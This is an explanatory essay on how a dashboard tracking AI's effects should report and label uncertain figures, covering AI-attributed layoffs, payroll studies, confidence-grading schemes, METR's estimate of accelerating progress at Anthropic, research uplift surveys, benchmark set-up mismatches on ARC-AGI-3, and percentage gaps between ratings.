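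Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports two figures from Goldman Sachs. Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, and construction work tied to data centres is an estimated 319,000 jobs above trend. The difference of 111,000 is not a meaningful measure of jobs created by AI.

The layoff figure adds up layoffs over 42 months, so a person whose employer blamed AI for a layoff in 2023 stays in the count even after finding another job. The count also depends on the reasons companies choose to give. A company with falling sales may prefer to blame AI, while another may avoid mentioning it. If a company uses AI instead of replacing 100 people who retire, it has 100 fewer jobs but adds nothing to the count.

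The construction figure is the difference between actual employment and an estimate of what it would otherwise have been, so it depends on the trend used for the estimate. Suppose 1 million people work in one type of construction. If a trend fitted to one period predicts 700,000 and a trend fitted to another predicts 850,000, the excess is either 300,000 or 150,000. Some of these workers would otherwise have had jobs on other building sites, so the excess is not a gain for the whole economy.

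A dashboard can show both of Goldman's figures in separate rows, labelled "layoffs that companies attributed to AI" and "estimated jobs above trend". It shouldn't put an arrow next to the running total of layoffs, which can only go up. Layoffs per quarter could have an arrow, but a rise might only mean that companies had become more willing to blame AI.

### Payroll studies

Comparing groups of workers in the same data is a better way to look for an effect. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab does this with records from ADP, which runs payrolls for one in six American workers. The lab ranks more than 730 occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could affect, and divides them into five groups. It then follows employment in the same 25,000 firms over the five years to April 2026. These firms had 4.6 million workers with a known occupation in November 2022, when ChatGPT came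 out.

| Employment growth per year since November 2022 | Least exposed occupations | Most exposed occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers of all ages | +2.0% | +1.1% | 0.9 points |
| Workers aged 22 to 25 | +2.0% | −3.8% | 5.8 points |

By April 2026 these rates had compounded to a fall of about 12% for young workers in the most exposed occupations and a rise of about 7% for those in the least exposed. Unlike Goldman's two figures, these have the same unit, source and period, so one can be subtracted from the other. A recession would affect both groups, so the subtraction would cancel part of its effect.

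The comparison can still be misleading if something other than AI affected the exposed occupations more. The lab's researchers found the same pattern after allowing for interest rates and remote work and leaving out the technology industry. But the lab also cites a study by Lambert and Schindler in which remote work explains the decline in junior hiring. Another study found the same age pattern in Denmark, but changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI. A third study suggests that some of the trends may have begun before ChatGPT.

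The sample leaves out firms that opened, closed or changed payroll provider during the five years, so it would miss young people who found work at new companies. The most exposed occupations make up 38.3% of its employment and the least exposed only 6.4%. The lab states that the sample doesn't represent the whole American labour market, so it isn't a sound basis for estimating job losses nationally. Workers aged 22 to 25 were only 7.4% of the sample, so a steep fall in employment among some of them hardly shows in the total.

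By contrast, Kharazian (2026) reports in *Does AI eliminate jobs?* that among more than 21,000 American firms, those that adopted AI increased employment by 10% and also hired more entry-level workers. Both results could be true, because firms that use AI may take business from rivals and grow while the most exposed occupations shrink across the economy. Firms that are already expanding may also be more likely both to buy AI and to hire.

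Most executives have noticed little so far. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in four countries, and nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average they expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three, while employees expected a rise of 0.5%. These are forecasts, and a dashboard should keep them out of a row on actual effects. The evidence supports two entries:

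"Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the US occupations most exposed to AI has been falling since November 2022, according to a large payroll sample that runs to April 2026. Researchers disagree about whether AI is the cause."

"Total US employment: no clear effect of AI."

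## Labelling confidence

A confidence label should give the size of the likely error, the main reason for it, and the date and version of the method. A note that researchers disagree about a cause warns readers, but they can't tell from it how wrong the entry might be or what would settle the disagreement.

The reason for low confidence matters because it determines what would help. A larger survey will fix imprecision if the problem is that only 50 hospitals answered, but not if the question was ambiguous. If a company has the evidence and won't publish it, outsiders can do little except decide how far to trust the people who have seen it.

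### Errors that no interval captures

Suppose 400 of a country's 1,000 hospitals, chosen at random, answer a survey, and 160 of them report that their doctors use AI for patient notes. The 95% range for the whole country is about 363 to 437 hospitals. If all 1,000 hospitals answered, there would be no range, because chance would no longer decide which hospitals were included. But the count could still be badly wrong if the managers who fill in the form don't know which doctors use AI on their own phones.

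An interval covers only the errors included in its calculation. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, warn that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty from an incomplete understanding of how a system works. A dashboard can't quantify this kind of error, but it can name it, give its likely direction, and print the result of at least one other reasonable method. The hospital entry might read "400 (363 to 437, sampling error only; probably too low, because managers may not know about private use)".

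### Three schemes for grading confidence

The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has one scale for confidence and another for likelihood. Confidence has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. Authors choose a level by judging the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and how well it agrees (low, medium or high). Likelihood is a probability expressed in words. The same probability can be held with different levels of confidence. For example, someone can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but very low confidence in that figure for a bent coin nobody has tossed.

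American intelligence analysts follow Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The directive includes a seven-step probability scale, with two permitted wordings for each step.

| IPCC term | Probability | Directive 203 term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |
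| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |

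An event with a probability of 60% is "likely" under the directive but "about as likely as not" for the IPCC. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 60–90% at NATO. A dashboard that uses one of these words therefore has to print its numerical range too.

Directive 203 also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. If an analyst writes "We have low confidence that a slowdown is very likely", some readers will conclude that a slowdown is unlikely, when the analyst meant that the evidence for a high probability was thin. IPCC authors have also had trouble with this distinction. According to *Confident, likely, or both*, critics found that they applied the framework inconsistently in a major report and that the differences between the framework's scales remain unclear.

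Epoch AI grades its estimates by the size of the error, which suits quantities that outsiders can know only roughly. Epoch AI's *Estimation* defines three grades for the figures in its database of AI models, such as the number of operations a developer used to train a model. Each grade stands for a 90% interval:

| Grade | Error factor | Interval around an estimate of 10²⁵ operations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
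| Confident | 3 times either way | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ | The developer reported everything except how efficiently its chips ran |
| Likely | 10 times either way | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | MedBERT: the chip and the training time are known, but not the precision of the arithmetic, which could change the result fourfold |
| Speculative | 31 times either way | 3.2 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ | GPT-4: second-hand reports give a rough idea of the hardware and training time |

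The top of a "Speculative" interval is nearly 1,000 times the bottom, which few people would guess from the word. "Likely" is also a confusing label, because it refers to a probability in the other two schemes and to an error factor here. A model's grade describes the most uncertain of three values: its training compute, size and amount of training data. If a developer disclosed a model's training compute but not the amount of data, the model could have a poor grade even though its compute figure is very accurate. Anyone building a dashboard that shows only the compute figure should work out a new grade for it.

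None of the schemes does everything a dashboard needs. Error factors suit estimates on a ratio scale, such as numbers of chips, and probability words suit forecasts. The IPCC's confidence levels are the best fit for directional entries. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors who know the sign of a quantity but not its size to assign a confidence level if they can, and to explain why they don't expect the opposite sign. They also advise against writing "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know".

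When a group is choosing a confidence level, the same guidance recommends that each member write down a judgement before the discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it.

### How people read the words

People attach very different numbers to the same word. In their 2019 review, van der Bles and colleagues note that one person may take "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance and another at least 75%. Training doesn't remove the problem. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* describes a Scottish study in which 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One of them took "triggering is likely" to mean avalanches on 8 slopes out of 100. The meaning of "likely" may depend on the stakes, since a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche is high for someone about to cross the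 slope.

Defining the terms in a separate table hardly helps. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarises experiments in which readers took the IPCC's terms for high probabilities to mean lower ones than intended, and its terms for low probabilities to mean higher ones. Giving readers the conversion table reduced the mismatch only slightly.

Probability terms work better with their numerical ranges printed next to them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements that used the terms of Directive 203. Some saw the range in brackets after the term, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Others could open a table or hover over the term to see the range, and a control group saw only the words. Only the bracketed ranges brought people's interpretations substantially closer to the directive's definitions. *On measuring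 agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* cites a similar experiment with 1,202 people and NATO's terms, in which words with ranges and ranges alone both did better than words alone.

A dashboard has to explain its confidence grades in each entry. If "medium confidence" is explained only on a methods page, most readers will supply their own meaning.

### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

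The evidence suggests that showing a wide range on a dashboard entry would reduce readers' trust only slightly. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) covers four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in all. The researchers added uncertainty to short news texts, as words or numerical ranges. Some of the texts were on contested subjects such as immigration and climate change. Numerical ranges lowered trust only a little. People's existing views affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

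In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. Giving a range made the number seem slightly less trustworthy and had no effect on trust in its source. Stating that a number was uncertain, without saying how uncertain, lowered trust in both the number and its source, though still not by much.

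A dashboard therefore has little reason to hide a figure's range and some reason to avoid saying only that the figure is uncertain. These experiments covered single readings of official statistics, so they don't show how a policymaker reacts after seeing the same figure revised five times, which is more common for someone following AI.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

How much AI speeds up AI research is the hardest entry to label, because AI companies hold most of the evidence. The best public attempt so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers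 and the use of AI.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the ECI, the composite scale of capability. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong comment, gives the later trend as 29 points a year. METR estimates that this is 1.9 times the earlier rate, which implies that the models had been gaining about 15 points a year.

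METR gives several ranges around this estimate, and they mean different things:

| Range | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.8 times | 95% confidence interval for the main calculation |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | Results from other ways of doing the analysis |
| 1.3 to 3 times | Values that would not surprise METR for Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks, where its overall estimate is about 2 |

The second range is wider than the first because a confidence interval leaves out uncertainty about the method. dprkay's redrawn charts show how much the method can matter. In them, a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the data quite well. Suppose scores had been rising by 15 points a year, then rose by 29 in one year, with 5 of those points coming from a single jump. The yearly gain is 1.9 times the old one if the jump is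 counted as part of the trend, but only 1.6 times if it isn't. Whether to count it depends on whether such jumps will keep happening, which one year of data can't show.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it had been about 1.7 before recent models that Anthropic used only internally were added. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

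These ranges don't cover other doubts. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and scores on well-specified tasks may not reflect broader ability. The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, while nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was only catching up with OpenAI. Both could accept the figure of 1.9. Without AI, progress would have been about 1.2 times the old rate if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, but it might have been close to twice the old rate if nostalgebraist is right.

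### Evidence that readers can't see

Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing most of its best evidence, but METR could list what was missing. The list includes key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts.

Mowshowitz takes METR to imply that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. A dashboard team can't raise its confidence based on data it hasn't seen, but it can give some weight to METR's judgement, because METR took no payment and has a record of publishing findings that companies dislike. In May, for example, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately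 support its own conclusion, although METR agreed with it.

The label should still mention what might bias the assessors. According to Bot Mutiny, METR disclosed that one team member had been offered a job at Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

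Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The company told investors that it might reach this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't settle the question, because the interval includes values well below and well above 2. A dashboard should print the interval next to the threshold and mark the row as undecided.

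### Why a twofold speed-up can need a tenfold uplift

METR's 1.9 measures how fast models improve. Uplift measures how much AI speeds up the people who improve them, and it could be much larger. Cotra explains the difference in steps:

1. Models improve because developers use more computing power and because they find better methods. Suppose each contributes half of normal progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2. If methods contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for some of the speed-up having other causes and uses a range of 2 to 3.
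2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and only the work speeds up, progress on methods rises with the square root of the uplift. An uplift of 4 to 9 is then necessary to speed it up by 2 to 3 times.
3. Better methods become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After several months of faster progress, the necessary uplift is higher still, perhaps 10.

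Cotra calls this very uncertain. The second step depends heavily on the exponent for researchers' work, which nobody has measured well. If it were 0.7 instead of 0.5, meaning that researchers' work mattered more than experiments, the necessary uplift would be about 3 to 5, and if it were 0.3, about 10 to 39. The calculation shows that 1.9 and 10 are compatible, but a dashboard should not print 10 as an estimate of uplift.

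### Trials, surveys and completed tasks

The direct evidence on uplift comes from sources that disagree widely.

| Source | What it measures | Result | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's coding trial, early 2026 | Speed of software developers on tasks with and without AI | 1.04x to 1.2x | Too low |
| Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | Employees' own estimates of their uplift | About 4x | Probably too high |
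| Informal polls of Anthropic staff, October 2026 | The same, with less thought | Up to 12x | Probably too high |
| OpenAI's internal records, October 2026 | Share of 2-to-4-hour research tasks that agents complete unaided | 46%, up from 23% in March | Unclear; not a measure of uplift |

The trial randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. This is normally the most reliable design, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains why it no longer works well here. Some developers declined to take part, or left out certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take 2 hours without AI. With AI, half of them take 30 minutes and the other half take 1 hour 48 minutes. The total falls from 200 hours to 115, an uplift of 1.74x. If the developer leaves the first half out of the trial because they would be tedious to do without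 AI, the trial will measure an uplift of only 1.11x.

Running several agents at once causes a different error. If each task still takes 2 hours but the developer finishes three in that time, a trial that times individual tasks will find no uplift, although output has tripled. METR's results are therefore better read as showing "at least a little" uplift than as an estimate of its size.

Surveys avoid both problems but depend on people estimating how long their work would have taken without AI. It is also unclear what the employees meant by 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one reading, that AI helps as much as if every technical employee worked four times as fast in meetings and while thinking as well as when writing code, and calls an uplift of that size very unlikely. An employee who used to spend half of the day on code and now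 writes it four times as fast has an overall uplift of 1.6x, but might report either 4x or 1.6x.

Counts of code have a similar weakness. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that its eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. EconoTimes reports that METR gave little weight to the October polls because staff had answered them without much deliberation. Cotra finds it notable that the polls' top figure is close to the tenfold uplift calculated above. But two uncertain numbers can agree by accident, and expectations had been far lower. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

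OpenAI published its figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November 2026. Estimating uplift from them takes an extra step. Suppose a task takes a person 3 hours, and handing it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the person does the whole task. At a success rate of 23%, the average task takes 0.5 + 0.77 × 3, or 2.8 hours, an uplift of 1.07x. At 46% it takes 2.1 hours, an uplift of 1.42x. If handing over and checking took no time, the same success rates would give 1.30x and 1.85x.

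The average success rate also depends on which tasks staff hand over. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If staff gave agents only these two kinds of task, and the share that involved monitoring rose from 30% to 60%, the average would rise from 41% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. The dashboard should therefore print the completion rate as OpenAI reports it, in its own row, and not convert it.

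### When a biased survey can still show a trend

Anthropic's surveys put coding uplift at 1.25x and, seven months later, at 4x. An uplift of 1x means AI has no effect, so the gain is the uplift minus 1. This rose from 0.25 to 3, a factor of 12. Since log₂ 12 is about 3.6, the gain doubled about 3.6 times in seven months, or about once every two months.

Suppose employees always report three times the true gain. The true gains were then 0.083 and 1, which still differ by a factor of 12. As with time horizons, a constant proportional bias does not change the doubling time.

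| Assumption | First survey | April 2026 | Doubling time of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff are right | 1.25x | 4x | 2.0 months |
| Staff report three times the true gain in both surveys | 1.08x | 2x | 2.0 months |
| Staff are right at first, but report three times the true gain in April | 1.25x | 2x | 3.5 months |

The last row shows what happens if the bias grows, which it might for several reasons. Anthropic had introduced a powerful new model, Claude Mythos Preview, shortly before the April survey, and people may overrate a tool while it is new. As AI makes it easier to write extra programs and reports, staff may count work they would never have bothered to do by hand. The respondents or the wording of the question may also have changed. METR had criticised a previous Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. If the company improved the next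 survey, it may have introduced a series break.

The bias may not be proportional. In METR's first coding trial, in early 2025, AI slowed experienced developers by 19%, but they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster, and a proportional bias can't turn a loss into a gain. If employees in the first Anthropic survey added 0.2 to the true figure, the true gain then was only 0.05, and it would have grown much faster since than the survey suggests.

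Even if the bias was constant, the doubling time rests on two surveys, the first of them close to 1x, where small errors change the estimate most. If the first result had been 1.1x instead of 1.25x, the doubling time would be 1.4 months, and if it had been 1.4x, 2.4 months. A dashboard can print "staff-reported uplift is rising fast", but it should print "doubling every two months" only with the two results behind it.

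### A label for the entry

The sources agree that AI now speeds up at least some research work, but they don't support a single value for uplift. The dashboard can give METR's estimate of the pace of progress as a number with a range, and uplift as a direction:

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Main statement | Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. |
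| AI's role | AI is speeding up researchers' work, and the effect is growing. Its size is not measurable at present. |
| Confidence | Medium that progress at Anthropic has sped up: most ways of analysing the scores show it, but they all use similar tests. Low that AI is the main cause: METR thinks so, but other explanations fit the public data. |
| Main reason for doubt | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. |
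| Errors outside the range | Tests near saturation; scores that may not reflect less well-specified work; a possible one-off jump from new training methods or larger models. |
| Method and date | METR's assessment of November 5, 2026, using Anthropic's version of the ECI. Other developers may differ. |
| What would change this label | Publication of the redacted evidence, or a similar assessment of another developer. |

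This is too long for a screen with twenty rows. The dashboard can show the main statement and the confidence line, and the rest can open when a reader selects the row. If there is room, the reason for doubt should stay visible too, because readers might take "low confidence" on its own to mean that METR did poor work.

### A correction log

A confidence label applies to one version of an entry, so the dashboard also needs a public list of changes. ODNI requires analysts to explain how their major judgements differ from those they published before. In AI, Epoch AI publishes a list of changes to its database, the *Changelog*. The entry for June 19, 2024 shows that the database began defining its confidence field by 90% intervals on that date. Readers would need to know this to compare older grades with newer ones.

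Small errors belong in the log as well. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in its staff survey as a "no". In a survey of 20 people, that would move the result by 5 percentage points. METR published its original review and an updated one that reflected Anthropic's planned changes, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can therefore see what the error was and who caught it.

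A dashboard that had followed Anthropic's progress through the autumn of 2026 might have a log like this. The dashboard is invented, but the figures are real:

| Date | Old entry | New entry | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 6 | About 1.7 times | About 1.9 times | New data | METR's estimate includes recent internal models |
| November 9 | 95% interval: 1.3 to 3 | 95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8 | Our error | We had printed METR's overall judgement as a statistical interval |
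| November 10 | Compared with the previous twelve months | Compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Our error | We had copied the comparison period from a summary |

Both errors are easy to make. Mowshowitz calls 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, and Cotra says the comparison is with the previous twelve months. The column for the type of change matters most in the first line, because without it a reader might think that Anthropic had sped up further in early November, when METR had only added models to the calculation.

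After a year or so, the team should count how many of its errors made AI progress look too fast and how many made it look too slow. If nearly all the errors are in the same direction, the team has probably been checking the figures that surprised it and accepting the ones it expected without checking them.

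## Percentage gaps between series that do not match

Dashboard readers often want to know how far one company or country is behind another, and a percentage seems to settle it in a single number. "A is *x*% behind B" means:

*x* = 100 × (B − A)/B

If A is 80 and B is 100, A is 20% behind B, but B is 25% ahead of A, because the first percentage is a share of 100 and the second is a share of 80. A dashboard therefore has to label which of the two it shows.

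A percentage gap between A and B has a clear meaning if both measure the same quantity, by the same method, for the same date, on a ratio scale. To see how much a mismatch matters, a team can take one item that appears in both series and calculate the gap between its two values. That gap should be zero, so any difference comes from the mismatch alone.

| Condition that fails | One thing, measured twice | Apparent gap |
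|---|---|---|
| Same quantity | An invented app with 125 million weekly users and 200 million monthly users | 38% behind itself |
| Same method | GPT-6.2 Astra on the test ARC-AGI-3: 70.3% on one set-up, 100% on another | 30% behind itself |
| Same date | Anthropic's revenue: $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, $17.0 billion in the third | 32% behind itself |

If mismatched series can show a 32% gap between a company and itself, a similar gap between two rivals with the same mismatch is no evidence that they differ. The condition about scales fails in another way, because the percentage changes when someone moves the scale's zero point.

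### One test, two set-ups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scores systems on how few actions they need. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that 100% means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as a human baseline. A score of 70.3% therefore does not mean that a system completed 70.3% of the levels.

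ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two set-ups. The standard one gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one uses features designed by the model's developer. For GPT-6 Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. The standard scores below for the three newest models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

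| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results* table, which doesn't label the set-up. The score is probably an adapted one, since the same column gives Gemini 4 Argon's adapted score.

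GPT-6.2 Astra is 13% behind Fable 5.2 on the standard set-up but 2% ahead on the adapted one. Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra's adapted score of 100% with Fable 5.2's standard score of 81.2% would wrongly put Fable 5.2 19% behind. Mowshowitz gave Fable 5.2's standard score as 79% in November, which would still leave GPT-6.2 Astra 11% behind on that set-up.

ARC Prize regards only the standard set-up as a like-for-like comparison between companies. It treats the adapted set-up as a test of how well a model works with its own company's tools. A customer who will use those tools has good reason to care more about the adapted score.

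Even a shared test set-up can favour one model. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 set-up, against 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) then reported that its model did far better when it could keep its reasoning and condense old material. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official set-up had discarded the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. The dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features available for Claude, which would have made the conditions unequal.

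Scores on the standard set-up also depend on how much the model reasons. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% there at its "low" effort setting and 62.7% at its highest, but between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting on the adapted set-up. A comparison on the standard set-up therefore also needs to state the effort setting.

A change of set-up can distort a trend as easily as it can distort a comparison between rivals. ARC Prize lists scores of 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. The July score predates ARC Prize's adapted results, so a line through both points would show a rise of 92 points in two months, while the rise on the standard set-up was 55 points. Progress was extraordinary either way, but a dashboard needs a separate line for each set-up.

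Some comparisons fail for several reasons at once. Zeng and colleagues reported that Claude models scored 98.98% in their set-up, when the best verified score of any model was below 10%. Their result was self-reported and came from the test's public games, on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.33%, compared with 7.78% on the games that ARC Prize does not publish. They also ran a stronger model on any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. Their set-up may still be very good, but the difference between 98.98% and 7.78% doesn't measure how much it contributed.

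Published scores can also change while their labels stay the same. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* cites an investigation by Fortune, which compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that five figures had changed. One of them, the FrontierMath score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78%. A model that scored 90% would have gone from 2.5% ahead of Fable in relative terms to 15% ahead, though neither model had changed. Scores can also differ between sources. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, gave GPT-6 Astra's standard score as 66% in a post, while ARC Prize's own table lists 62.7%. A dashboard's maintainers should therefore save a copy of each page they use and prefer the table published by the organization that ran the test.

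### Percentages of a rating

LM Arena, the leaderboard on which visitors choose between two models' answers, uses chess-style ratings. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If model A is rated *d* points above model B, visitors should prefer A's answer in this share of comparisons:

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

For two models rated 1,500 and 1,400, the formula gives a 64% chance that a visitor prefers the stronger one. The higher rating is 7% above the lower one. If LM Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, these two would become 500 and 400, and the lead would be 25%. Visitors would still prefer the stronger model 64% of the time, since the difference would still be 100 points.

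Stanford University's widely read AI Index has reported the gap between the United States and China as a percentage. Its 2025 edition put the top American model 9.26% ahead of the best Chinese one on LM Arena in January 2024 and 1.70% ahead in February 2025. The 2026 edition reported an American lead of 2.7% in March 2026.

Converting the percentages back into win rates makes them easier to interpret. If the leading model's rating was about 1,400 in February 2025, a lead of 1.70% was about 23 points, and visitors would have preferred the American model 53% of the time. If the leading rating was about 1,500 in March 2026, a lead of 2.7% was about 39 points, or a win rate of 56%. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating would change the percentage leads to 6% and 9% without changing the point gaps or the win rates.

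A general rise in ratings also shrinks percentage gaps. A 100-point lead is 10% when the ratings are 1,100 and 1,000, but 7% when they are 1,500 and 1,400. This alone cannot explain the fall from 9.26% to 1.70%, because the ratings would have had to rise more than fivefold. The AI Index was therefore right that the gap on this leaderboard had narrowed sharply. But a 1.70% gap does not mean that Chinese models were 98.3% as good.

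### Scores with a ceiling

A benchmark score has a true zero, so it avoids this problem, but it also has a ceiling. Suppose one pair of systems scores 98% and 96% on a test, and another pair scores 60% and 58%. Both gaps are 2 points. As a percentage of the stronger system's score, the gap is 2.0% in the first pair and 3.3% in the second. But the weaker system makes twice as many errors as the stronger one in the first pair (4 in 100 against 2), and only 5% more in the second (42 against 40). The second pair therefore has the larger percentage gap in scores but the smaller one in errors.

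Which figure matters depends on the use. A company that pays someone to correct each error would pay twice as much for corrections if it chose the system that scores 96% over the one that scores 98%. A student who wants help with homework would hardly notice the difference.

The ceiling can also hide a difference completely. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, needed an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on the adapted set-up of ARC-AGI-3. A later model that completed every level with 80% fewer actions would be much more efficient, but it could not score above 100%. From then on, a chart of scores would show the two companies as tied.

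### Why a ceiling makes rivals converge

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a general property of scores with a ceiling. The paper compares a leading developer, which spends more on computing power every year, with a developer on a fixed budget. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better methods, so even the fixed budget buys more each year. The paper calls the fixed-budget models "meek", after the biblical line about the meek inheriting the earth.

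The comparison uses effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in methods. Each year in the paper's illustration, chips deliver 1.36 times as much computing power per dollar, better methods make that computing power 2.8 times as effective, and the leader triples its spending. The fixed-budget developer's effective compute is therefore multiplied by about 3.8 each year (*a*), and the leader's by about 11.4 (*b*).

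Let *P*(*C*) be the performance of a model trained with effective compute *C*. The paper requires *P* to be smooth and never to fall as *C* rises. It calls *P* a meek metric if, for every *b* > *a* > 1 and every starting value *C*₀ > 0:

*P*(*b*ᵗ*C*₀) − *P*(*a*ᵗ*C*₀) → 0 as *t* → ∞

The gap in measured performance eventually disappears, even though the leader's advantage in computing power keeps growing. If the gap does not disappear, *P* is a "mighty" metric, and the lead may grow without limit or settle at a constant.

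Any measure with a ceiling is meek. Performance never falls as computing power grows, and it cannot pass the ceiling, so it must approach some highest value. Both developers' computing power grows without limit, so their performance approaches the same value and the gap between them goes to zero.

The paper's main theorem covers measures without a ceiling. If the growth of such a measure is regular enough (its rate of change with respect to log log *C* must eventually only rise or only fall), the measure is meek if and only if:

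*P*(*C*)/log log *C* → 0 as *C* → ∞

When *C* rises from 10²⁵ to 10⁵⁰, log log *C* rises only from 4.05 to 4.75 (using natural logarithms). A measure has to grow even more slowly than log log *C* for the gap to close.

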